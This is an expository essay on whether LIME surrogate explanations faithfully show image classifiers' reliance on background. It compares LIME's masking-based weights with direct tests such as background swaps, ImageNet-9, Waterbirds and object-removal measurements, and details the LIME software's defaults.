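# Do local surrogate explanations faithfully show how image classifiers rely on background?

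## The wolf and husky experiment and the question it raises

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number, the class score, for each class on a fixed list ("wolf", "husky", "acoustic guitar"). The class with the highest score is the prediction. The classifier learns its rule for turning pixels into scores from labelled pictures. Training adjusts its internal parameters until the scores mostly agree with the labels. The rule can use any pattern that improves this agreement, including patterns that have nothing to do with the object.

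Backgrounds often contain clues to an object's class. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) note that recognition algorithms classify cows correctly on an Alpine pasture but miss or misclassify them on a beach. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much information the background carries by itself. They sorted pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, removed the objects, and trained classifiers on what remained. These classifiers were around 40 to 50% accurate, compared with 11% for random guessing. A classifier that receives whole pictures has the same background information, but whether it uses that information has to be tested.

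One way to find out is to hide part of a picture and see how the score changes. Local surrogate methods do this for one picture at a time. They hide many different combinations of patches, record the classifier's score for each altered picture, and fit a simple model (the surrogate) to the results. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum with one coefficient per patch, and people read that coefficient, the surrogate weight, as the patch's contribution to the score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and reported the experiment with wolves and huskies that most people remember the paper for.

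### The experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a classifier with a known fault. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They trained only a logistic regression (a weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1) on these photographs. Its features were the values at the first max-pooling layer of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained. That layer sits early in the network, where the values still mostly describe edges, colours and brightness at particular places in the picture, rather than parts such as snouts and ears, which come much later, if at all.

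On another 60 photographs, the resulting classifier predicted "wolf" if there was "snow (or light background at the bottom)" and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, then saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky with snow as a wolf. The students were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether each student had named snow, background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

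| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

This is a large shift, and it is the right one for someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier. Some of it may come from the design. Every student saw the same pictures and was asked the same question twice, and no group took the second look without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of snow after seeing two mistakes in ten predictions, so a second look alone might well have led a few more to think of it, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the rise to 25. Ribeiro and colleagues call the sample small.

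The experiment establishes less about LIME than about the students. The experimenters had built the fault into the classifier, and the 60 further predictions showed it without any explanation. LIME's highlighted patches then agreed with what the experimenters knew. This is some evidence for LIME, since a method that highlighted patches at random would have failed. But Ribeiro and colleagues had no comparison classifier. They could have trained one on photographs in which half the wolves and half the huskies stood in snow, so that snow could not help it, and checked whether LIME's explanation of a husky in snow still highlighted the snow. Snow makes large, bright, even patches, and covering them with grey alters a picture considerably. A method that highlighted snow for every classifier would have produced the same explanation here, and probably the same 25 answers.

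The 2016 paper does check numerically whether the explanations match the model, but on text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each model used at most ten words for any review. They knew which words these were, and LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. This measure, recall, accounts for important words that an explanation misses but not for unimportant words that it includes. It also does not carry over to pictures, where hiding a patch means painting something else in its place.

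Retellings have made the experiment look like stronger evidence than it is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay on a similar story about neural networks and tanks, quotes a 2017 article in which a network learned to tell dogs from wolves by the snow and the grass, as if this had happened by accident. Even a careful research paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), describes the experiment as showing that an Inception-V3 model relied on snow. The fault was in a small logistic regression trained on 20 hand-picked pictures, not in Inception. *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023) reports similar explanations from a similarly biased training set. Neither experiment measured how often a classifier with a large, ordinary training set goes wrong in this way.

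### Where and what

LIME's explanation of the misclassified husky highlights patches that contain snow, but those patches are also nearly white, smooth and low in the frame. Hiding them removes all of these properties together, so the drop in the "wolf" score doesn't show which one the classifier responds to. This is why the phrase "or light background at the bottom" matters. The explanation shows where in the picture the score comes from, and people who see snow there infer that the classifier relies on snow.

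The evaluators' scoring could not detect this either, because they counted "snow", "background" and anything equivalent as the correct insight. That was good enough for deciding to distrust the classifier, but not for predicting what it will do next. If the feature is brightness near the bottom of the picture, the classifier will call a husky on a pale beach a wolf, and may call a wolf on deeply shaded snow a husky. If the feature is the texture of snow, it will make neither mistake. I think brightness is the better guess, because the features came from an early Inception layer, but telling the two apart takes new pictures, with sand in place of snow or the same snow darkened.

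Other explanation methods try to identify directly what the classifier is responding to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes one that assigns relevance separately to internal features that people can identify with concepts, so that a prediction of "dog" divides into so much for "fur" and so much for "eye". This method needs access to the network's inner layers. LIME does not, which is a large part of its appeal, but the trade-off is that it can explain predictions only in terms of image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which cannot be explained by the presence or absence of patches because the sepia tone is in every one of them.

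### Reliance, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

"The classifier relies on the background" can mean several things, so it helps to fix one. Background reliance is how much a classifier's output changes when the background changes and the object stays the same. Write f(o, b) for the score of some class when object o appears on background b. The reliance for that picture and one alternative background b′ is then the change

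f(o, b) − f(o, b′),

and one would normally average its size over many alternatives. Anyone who can edit pictures and run the classifier can measure this. Such a measurement is a direct test, because no explanation method comes into it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) sets up its comparison in this way: the same cut-out object, at the same size and position, appears once on a background from its own broad class and once on a background drawn without regard to class. The paper treats removing the background altogether as a separate comparison. The difference matters a good deal for LIME, which removes things.

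Relying on background is not always a fault in a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as a feature that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data. Their example is a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, which may predict the patient's age in one data set but is clinically irrelevant. Snow was spurious by construction in the 2016 training set, but it might be valid evidence in a wildlife survey of one region, since some animals live where there is more snow. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise. That judgment is separate from measuring how much a classifier relies on the signal, and can be made before or after the measurement.

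*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the properties researchers want explanations to have, defines faithfulness as an explanation's ability to capture how the model actually makes its decisions. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) distinguishes this from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is, and notes that studies with human participants have difficulty assessing faithfulness. The 27 students could say whether snow made sense to them as the cause of the model's mistake, but they had no way to check whether it was. Similarly, the fact that a zoologist would also look at the muzzle and ears does not make an explanation that highlights them more faithful.

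Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that published tests of faithfulness disagree because the definition leaves open what an explanation is supposed to mean about the model, which comparisons bear on that meaning, and how to combine those comparisons. They prove that three well-known criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from work on text but are easy to restate for images. Sufficiency measures whether the model's score holds up when only the highlighted part remains, and comprehensiveness measures whether the score falls when the highlighted part is removed. If an animal and its background are each enough to produce "wolf", an explanation that highlights only the background does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

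For background, most of these choices follow from how people use the explanation. Someone who reads a LIME picture as "this classifier depends on the snow" expects the output to change when the snow is replaced with grass, forest or tarmac. The relevant comparisons are between pictures of the same object on different real backgrounds. An explanation is therefore faithful about background if it indicates the same reliance on background that direct tests find.

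### Why a good fit is not enough

LIME has its own measure of quality, local fidelity, which is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to have local fidelity, meaning that it must match how the model behaves near the picture being explained. In practice, the nearby pictures are the masked ones, and local fidelity is how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's scores on them. People often report it as R squared, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always giving the average score. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using these same pictures to estimate how faithful an explanation is and showing the estimate to the user.

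No masked picture contains a different real background, and hiding a background can change a classifier's score differently from replacing it with another real one. A small example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. A picture of a husky on snow is divided into two patches, object and background. Each patch can be left visible or hidden by painting it light grey, so there are four possible pictures. Classifiers A and B give the following scores for "husky" and "wolf" respectively.

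| | Classifier A, score for "husky" | Classifier B, score for "wolf" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object and snow both visible | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Object visible, snow hidden | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Object hidden, snow visible | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Both hidden | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Surrogate weight of the object* | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| *Surrogate weight of the background* | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| *R squared of the surrogate* | 1 | 1 |
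| Same object on real grass | 0.89 | 0.20 |

In both cases a weighted sum reproduces all four scores exactly, so local fidelity is perfect. For classifier A, the background gets half of the total weight, yet moving the husky from snow to grass lowers the score by only 0.01. Classifier A treats real backgrounds almost the same but does badly when the dog appears against plain grey, which resembles nothing in its training. Shanklin and colleagues list such unfamiliar inputs, created by removing features, among the known problems in evaluating explanations. Classifier B outputs "wolf" only when the image has an animal and a bright lower half. Light grey paint is bright enough, so hiding the snow with it barely changes the score. The background therefore gets only 2.5% of the weight, even though replacing the snow with real grass lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20.

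The fitting worked in both columns. The surrogate correctly shows how the classifier's output changes when grey replaces a patch. A defender of LIME could say that the weights were only ever meant to show this, which would make both explanations faithful. That position is consistent, but it means the explanations no longer support the conclusion people want to draw about how the classifier relies on background.

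When there are more patches and the surrogate fits imperfectly, it can differ from the classifier in other ways. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured LIME's fit on a toy data set of points in two interlocking crescents, and found it significantly worse within a small radius of the point being explained than within a large one. Distant samples had pulled the surrogate towards the overall shape of the classifier. A single fidelity figure can hide this, because fidelity varies with the size of the neighbourhood. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict a quantity instead of a class, and found that surrogates could reach high fidelity to the network and still lose the predictive gains that set it apart from simpler models. His data were not pictures, so the result serves only as a warning that a surrogate may closely fit an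 image classifier and still miss the behaviour someone cares about.

Classifiers A and B also illustrate the two errors these explanations can make. The explanation of A overstates background reliance. If a classifier relies little or not at all on the background, overstatement is a false alarm that may lead a team to retrain or reject a sound classifier. The explanation of B understates background reliance, and the team finds out when the classifier fails to recognise wolves on grass. Which error is worse depends on the use. Subhash and colleagues make the same point about features in general: a patient or loan applicant who acts on a list of features needs every item to be real, whereas a scientist looking for leads can discard false ones but cannot recover what the list left out. An auditor who uses LIME as a first screen, with direct tests to follow, is in the scientist's position and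 should worry more about understatement. Someone who publishes the highlighted picture as proof of a fault should worry more about overstatement. Discounting all background weights by a fixed amount would help neither of them, because the same procedure, with the same grey paint, overstated reliance for A and understated it for B.

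## Measuring background reliance directly

The last row of the table, where the same object stood on real grass, exposed the misleading explanations for classifiers A and B. Filling in that row for a real classifier requires editing some images but no explanation method. Researchers do this in several ways that measure different things, so an explanation can agree with one direct test and contradict another.

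### Swapping the background

A swap comes closest to the definition of background reliance. The tester marks which pixels belong to the object (this outline is the mask), cuts the object out, pastes it at the same size and position onto backgrounds from other photographs, and runs the classifier on the results. For one picture and m replacement backgrounds, the average change in score is

R = (1/m) · ( |f(o, b) − f(o, b₁)| + … + |f(o, b) − f(o, bₘ)| ).

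The absolute values stop rises and falls from cancelling out. Papers usually report accuracy over a whole dataset, where new mistakes and corrections do cancel out. If new backgrounds cause 26 new mistakes in 100 pictures and correct 20 old ones, accuracy falls by 6 points, although 46 predictions have switched between right and wrong.

The best-known swap dataset is ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues built from their nine broad classes, with 450 test pictures per class. They cut the objects out with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and made two versions of the test set. In Mixed-Same, each object stands on a random background from its own class (a dog on another dog's background). In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a class picked at random. Their measure of reliance is

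BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The gap was 6 to 14 points for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for classifiers trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer class labels nor more training pictures explained much of the difference.

Mixed-Same is needed because pasting itself lowers accuracy. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images both have rough edges and traces of the old background, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of this effect. The effect can be large. The five ImageNet-trained classifiers were 91 to 97% accurate on the original pictures but only 70 to 85% accurate on Mixed-Same, where the background still came from the right class. Some of this loss may reflect real reliance on background, since a background from the right class can still be unusual for the object,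 such as a goldfish tank behind a shark. But comparing the originals directly with Mixed-Rand would have given a figure more than twice the BG-gap for all five.

The same problem affects another of the paper's findings, that classifiers need the background to get about 35% of the pictures right. The 35% counts pictures that the classifier got right in the original but wrong in Mixed-Rand. That includes errors caused by the pasting, so it is probably too high as a measure of reliance.

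An average over random backgrounds can also hide how badly a particular background misleads the classifier. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. A single insect background could make it label up to 52% of the other objects as insects. To judge an explanation of one picture, the tester therefore needs R for that picture rather than the dataset average, and preferably the largest change as well as the average.

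Xiao and colleagues also trained a classifier on Mixed-Rand, where the background gives no information about the label. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that all contained the right object, but it did worse than an ordinarily trained classifier on the original pictures. The husky experiment had no comparison classifier of this kind.

### Building the reliance in

Most ImageNet classifiers learn to rely on background from ordinary photographs, so nobody chose how strong that reliance is. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset built to induce it on purpose. Its pictures show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds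 are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in several ways and recorded its accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background. The table gives the lowest of the four accuracies and their average, weighted by how common each combination is in the training set. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on whichever combination currently has the highest error.

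| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The last two classifiers are almost equally accurate on average, so ordinary test results would not distinguish them, yet one fails on nearly every picture in its worst group. They also have the same architecture and training pictures, which makes pairs of classifiers like this useful for testing whether explanations reveal a difference in reliance on background.

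Worst-group accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of background because it compares different birds on land and water, so a species that is hard to recognise anywhere also lowers the figure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also describes a known error in which three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". If a classifier correctly calls one of them a landbird in a forest, it is marked wrong, in the group that people check for signs of reliance. Pasting each test bird onto both backgrounds and comparing the two scores avoids both problems, since the bird and its label stay the same.

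### Hiding the object or hiding the background

Two simpler tests need no second photograph. A background-only test hides the object and records what the classifier does with the rest. A removal test hides the background and records how much the score drops. With ∅ for a hidden part, they measure

background alone: f(∅, b) − f(∅, ∅)

background removed: f(o, b) − f(o, ∅).

Applied to the invented scores of classifiers A and B, they give very different answers from the swap.

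| Test | Classifier A, "husky" | Classifier B, "wolf" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the snow with real grass | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Hide the snow | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Show only the snow | 0.40 | 0.02 |

All three rows are correct measurements, though the result of hiding the snow also includes the classifier's response to the grey paint. The background-only test shows what the classifier can get from the snow alone, but a classifier may be able to use a background without needing it.

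Real classifiers also show this last distinction. When Xiao and colleagues tested ordinarily trained classifiers on pictures with the object missing, those trained on ImageNet were 12 to 21% accurate and those trained on the nine classes were 42 to 46% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing. Across architectures, classifiers that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on backgrounds alone, but they tended to have smaller BG-gaps, meaning that backgrounds misled them less. A high background-only score is therefore weak evidence that the background decides the prediction when an object is in view.

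The hole left by removing an object can also reveal the object's class. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier only on objects against plain black, yet it still classified about 23% of background-only pictures correctly. They attributed this to the size of the hole, since a large box suggests a different class from a small one. For one version of the test, they filled the hole with a repeated strip of the surrounding background. They avoided generative fill because a generative model might, for example, learn to put an insect on a flower with a missing piece, adding evidence for "insect" that wasn't in the photograph.

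### Removing one thing at a time

"Background" covers a lot, and a team that wants to repair a classifier needs to know which part of it matters. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, measure reliance on particular objects. (This is the same Ribeiro who introduced LIME.) They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects by hand, and a classifier that reports whether each kind of object is present. For a main object and a possible cue, such as a tennis racket and a person, they take the pictures that contain both, cover the cue with a grey box without covering the main object, and compute

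reliance on the cue = share of pictures in which the prediction for the main object changes.

Of roughly 2,700 pairs of objects, Plumb and colleagues found 29 in which removing one object, the cue, changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. For rackets and people, the prediction changed 63% of the time.

Some of the 29 would have been hard to guess from the training data. People appear in 54% of all COCO pictures and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, so the presence of a person doesn't help predict a toothbrush, yet the classifier relied on people to detect toothbrushes. A cat made it less likely to detect a tie. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues varied the correlation between objects in 13 pairs. For five of these pairs, the classifier lost little or no accuracy on a balanced test even when the correlation was nearly perfect. Counting how often objects appear together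 in the training pictures therefore can't replace running the classifier.

A grey box can change a prediction just because it looks out of place in a photograph, so Plumb and colleagues also compared unedited photographs. The classifier detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. This comparison has a different weakness, because rackets without people may be smaller, partly hidden or lying in a bag. The two results support each other well because the unedited photographs contain no grey boxes, and the edited ones differ from their originals only where the person was covered.

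Researchers have adapted object removal to vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the tester removes an object and asks the model whether it is in the image. A "yes" suggests that the model is answering from the surroundings, unless the editing has left part of the object behind. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses generated fill to separate objects that usually occur together, then measures how much this affects recognition. Because both test the effect of context when the object is gone, a model could pass them and still misname a real object in an unusual place.

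### Adding a suspected signal

When the worry is about something specific, the tester can add it to pictures that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues use this to certify the classifiers on which they then try out explanation methods. Their signals are a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blur over the background. They train a classifier on pictures in which one of these always accompanies a particular class j. Then they take pictures x without the signal s that the classifier does not assign to class j, add the signal, and count how many predictions change to j:

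spurious score = P( prediction for x with s added = j | prediction for x ≠ j ).

Suppose the tag accompanied "pre-puberty" in a set of hand X-rays. If 200 other X-rays get the tag and 180 of the predictions become "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a classifier "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for any of the three signals, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They use neither label for classifiers that fall in between.

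The wide gap between the cut-offs makes the comparison clear, but "normal" does not mean zero reliance, since a normal classifier may still change almost one prediction in ten. The score also omits changes in probability that don't change the predicted class. If adding the tag raises the probability of "pre-puberty" from 0.05 to 0.45 but another class stays ahead, the score doesn't count the change, although an explanation of the "pre-puberty" score might correctly highlight the tag. The test also requires a suspected feature to be chosen in advance. A high score for background blur shows that the classifier responds to blur, but not whether it would respond to snow.

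### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Training on much larger image collections has not eliminated background reliance. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) compares BG-gaps on ImageNet-9 and finds that transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, have larger gaps than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper's own model, which uses masking to keep the background out, has the smallest gap, at 2.4 points.

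*LeVLJEPA* (2026) gives ImageNet-9 results for three encoders trained on captioned pictures. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier trained on unedited ImageNet-9 pictures makes the prediction from those numbers. InfoNCE and SigLIP are the two established training methods in the comparison. The last column, the BG-gap, is the difference between the other two.

| Encoder | Drop from original to Mixed-Same | Drop from original to Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
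| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

The paper correctly reports that LeVLJEPA has the smallest drop in both columns. Once the shared effect of pasting is subtracted, though, SigLIP has a slightly smaller drop than the other two. All three models lose around 11 or 12 points when the background stops matching the class, so they probably rely on background about equally.

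*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written class names. An image-editing model put 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes on 20 new backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The test has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so the drop includes the effect of any changes the editing made to the object itself.

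Agarwal and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove reliance on background. They point to CounterAnimals, a benchmark of animal photographs split into an easy half and a hard half. The hard half is supposed to show unusual backgrounds, but its flamingos, for instance, also stand in different poses. This is a good objection to comparing different photographs. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that background causes only a small fraction of CLIP's errors on the benchmark, but they get this estimate by masking groups of patches and mapping which ones matter. That is itself an explanation method, so it can't be the standard for judging others.

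The largest effects come from a task in which the object provides little information. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested models on single frames from videos that show a person doing one action against the background of another. Choosing from 400 actions, CLIP named the person's action 4.32% of the time and the background's action 15.07% of the time. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind, did similarly. The bias was strongest for distinctive backgrounds. When the background came from a weather forecast, 89.09% of the predictions were "presenting weather forecast" and 3.64% were the person's action. However, a single frame shows very little movement, so the background may be the best clue available. These figures are therefore better evidence of how CLIP uses still frames than of how it would classify a clearly visible husky.

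### Masks, edges and implausible scenes

Every test that separates object from background depends on the mask. A mask that is too tight cuts off ears and tails, while one that is too loose includes some of the original background. Shadows and reflections don't clearly belong to either the object or the background. Xiao and colleagues dropped pictures for which GrabCut failed and removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand. This improves the measurement but leaves a sample of objects with clear outlines, and classifiers could well rely more on background for the blurred or half-hidden objects that were excluded.

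Even with a perfect mask, the object's lighting may not match its new background, as when a dog photographed in bright snow is pasted into a dim forest. Random backgrounds also produce unrealistic scenes, such as a fish on a motorway. If the classifier mislabels the fish, it may have relied on the water, or it may just handle unusual images badly. Mixed-Same controls for cut-out edges but not for unrealistic scenes. Generated backgrounds blend better, but generating them can alter the object.

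A tester can reduce these problems by choosing plausible replacement backgrounds, such as grass, sand and tarmac for a husky, and by also pasting each cut-out dog onto a different patch of snow as a control. If the score falls as much on the new snow as on grass, the pasting caused the drop. If the score holds steady on the new snow but falls on grass, sand and tarmac, the classifier almost certainly relies on something about the snow.

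### Reliance that helps and reliance that fails

Xiao and colleagues note that people use context too, and that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to tell runways from streets and found that removing the aeroplanes changed its prediction for 50.7% of runway pictures. Aeroplanes are good evidence of a runway, but a classifier that relies on them may fail to recognise an empty one.

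Background can also lower accuracy when the object is fully visible. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to count details of altered versions of familiar things, such as the stripes on an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21.09 points. The task was counting, not classification, but the result shows why a tester should record the direction of a change as well as its size.

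How much a given reliance costs depends on how often the cue is missing. Plumb and colleagues point out that accuracy measured separately with and without the cue lets one estimate performance for any mixture of the two. If a fraction q of racket pictures contains a person, their classifier detects

q × 86.6% + (1 − q) × 41.2%

of the rackets. In COCO, q is 0.99, which gives 86.1%, and the reliance looks harmless. With people in half of the pictures the figure is 63.9%, and in a shop's catalogue of rackets on white paper it would be about 41%. The classifier and its reliance on people are the same in all three cases. No test on the classifier can supply q, which has to come from someone who knows what pictures it will meet in use.

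## Building a LIME explanation of an image, step by step

Every direct test starts with a guess about which part of the image matters, such as the background, the snow, or the person holding the racket, and changes that part while keeping the rest the same. LIME doesn't need such a guess. It divides the image into patches by colour and position alone, and a person decides afterwards which patches are background. This is convenient for a first look at an unfamiliar classifier, but the surrogate weights measure something different from a background swap. Going through the procedure step by step shows what they measure.

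### Making and scoring the masked pictures

In this example, x is a photograph of a wolf on snow and f(x) is a classifier's score for "wolf". LIME first divides x into d patches called superpixels. The LIME software does this with quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and groups pixels around the places where these points are densest. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed the image version of LIME mathematically in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* and also ran it on photographs from the ImageNet competition, where quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph on average.

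In the second step, LIME draws a list of zeros and ones, z = (z₁, …, z_d), with one entry per patch. A 1 leaves the patch visible and a 0 hides it, so a list of all ones represents the unaltered photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues call such a list the interpretable representation and distinguish it from the classifier's input, which still consists of pixels with three colour values each.

The third step turns each list back into a picture. For a pixel u in patch j,

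masked pixel u = zⱼ · (original pixel u) + (1 − zⱼ) · (fill pixel u),

so a visible patch keeps its pixels and a hidden one gets the fill. With 60 patches there are 2⁶⁰ possible masked pictures, more than a billion billion. The software makes 1,000 of them.

The fourth step runs the classifier on all the masked pictures and records the scores. This step takes most of the time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction by the Inception network. The same runs can be used to explain several classes, because the classifier returns a score for each class. Each class then gets its own surrogate and weights. For one picture, Inception's top three classes were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21), and Ribeiro and colleagues show a different explanation for each. The top prediction, "electric guitar", was wrong, and its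 explanation highlights the fretboard.

### Fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues first state the problem in a form that covers text, tables and images alike:

explanation of x = the g in G that makes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) as small as possible.

Here G is the set of possible surrogates, such as all weighted sums or all decision trees, and g is one of them. The loss L measures how badly g reproduces the classifier f on altered versions of x, and πₓ makes versions closer to x count more. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum, because a surrogate with hundreds of weights might fit better but would be too hard for people to understand.

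For images, g is a weighted sum,

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

where wⱼ is the surrogate weight of patch j and w₀ is the predicted score when every patch is hidden. (The formula in the 2016 paper has no w₀, but the software fits one.) The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the n masked pictures:

L = Σᵢ π⁽ⁱ⁾ · ( f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − g(z⁽ⁱ⁾) )².

x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th masked picture, z⁽ⁱ⁾ is its list of zeros and ones, and π⁽ⁱ⁾ is how much it counts. If the classifier gives a masked picture 0.70 and the surrogate predicts 0.60, the squared error is 0.01, and a picture with π = 0.5 adds 0.005 to the loss.

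The software calculates π with an exponential kernel,

π = exp( −D² / (2ν²) ),

in which D is the distance between the masked picture and the original, and ν is the kernel width. D is the cosine distance between the list z and the list of all ones. As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, it depends only on how many patches are hidden:

D = 1 − √(fraction of patches still visible).

With the default width of 0.25, a picture with a quarter of its patches hidden gets π = 0.87, and one with half of them hidden gets 0.50. This weight depends only on the fraction of patches hidden, so a picture missing one large patch of sky gets the same weight as one missing a small patch at the tip of an ear.

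### The 2016 paper and the software

The LIME software differs from the procedure in the 2016 paper at almost every step, so someone who reads that a team "used LIME" may picture the wrong procedure.

| | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | Software defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches | Any standard superpixel algorithm | Quickshift |
| Fill | Grey | The patch's own mean colour |
| Which patches stay visible | Draw a number at random, then draw that many patches | Toss a fair coin for each patch |
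| Masked pictures | 5,000 in a timing test and 15,000 in simulations, both on other data | 1,000 |
| Distance | L2 distance suggested for images | Cosine distance between on/off lists |
| Fit | K-Lasso, with K = 10 in the image example | Ridge regression on all patches |
| Display | Positive patches only, with the rest greyed out | The five patches with the largest positive weights, outlined |

The rule for choosing visible patches affects how closely the masked pictures resemble the original photograph. Under the 2016 rule, every number of visible patches is equally likely, so about a quarter of the masked pictures keep at least three quarters of their patches. When a coin toss decides each of the 60 patches, about 97% of the masked pictures have between 22 and 38 patches hidden, and only about 1 in 15,000 keeps three quarters or more. A typical run therefore contains the original photograph,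 which the software always includes, and hardly any other pictures that resemble it. The kernel can do little about this, because it can only reweight the pictures it gets. The "neighbourhood" of the wolf photograph consists mostly of pictures in which roughly half the wolf and half the snow are hidden.

The distances also differ. Cosine distance treats all patches the same, whereas L2 distance adds up the squared differences between pixels. Painting a bright field of snow grey therefore moves a picture much further from the original than painting over a patch that was already nearly grey. Under the 2016 suggestion, pictures with the snow painted over would count less just because the snow was bright.

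The third difference is in the fit. K-Lasso allows at most K non-zero weights. Testing every possible set of K patches would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K patches with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero. They then fit those K by ordinary least squares and give every other patch a weight of zero. Ridge regression keeps every patch and adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls all the weights towards zero. This penalty has a small effect. Garreau and Mardaoui treat λ as zero in their analysis because there are so many more samples than patches, and a rough calculation with λ = 1 and the other defaults gives a shrinkage of about 1%. The penalty shrinks all the weights by roughly the same fraction, so it hardly affects the background share.

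These settings still hold. According to piwheels' *lime*, a list of the package's releases, the newest version dates from June 2020, before Garreau and Mardaoui described the software. The reference manual for the LIME package gives the same sample count, distance, kernel width, regression and number of displayed patches, but its entry for the fill colour is only "TODO". An extract from the code in Snyk's *lime.wrappers.scikit_image.SegmentationAlgorithm*, a page of code samples, shows that the software uses each patch's mean colour unless the user supplies a single colour for all of them.

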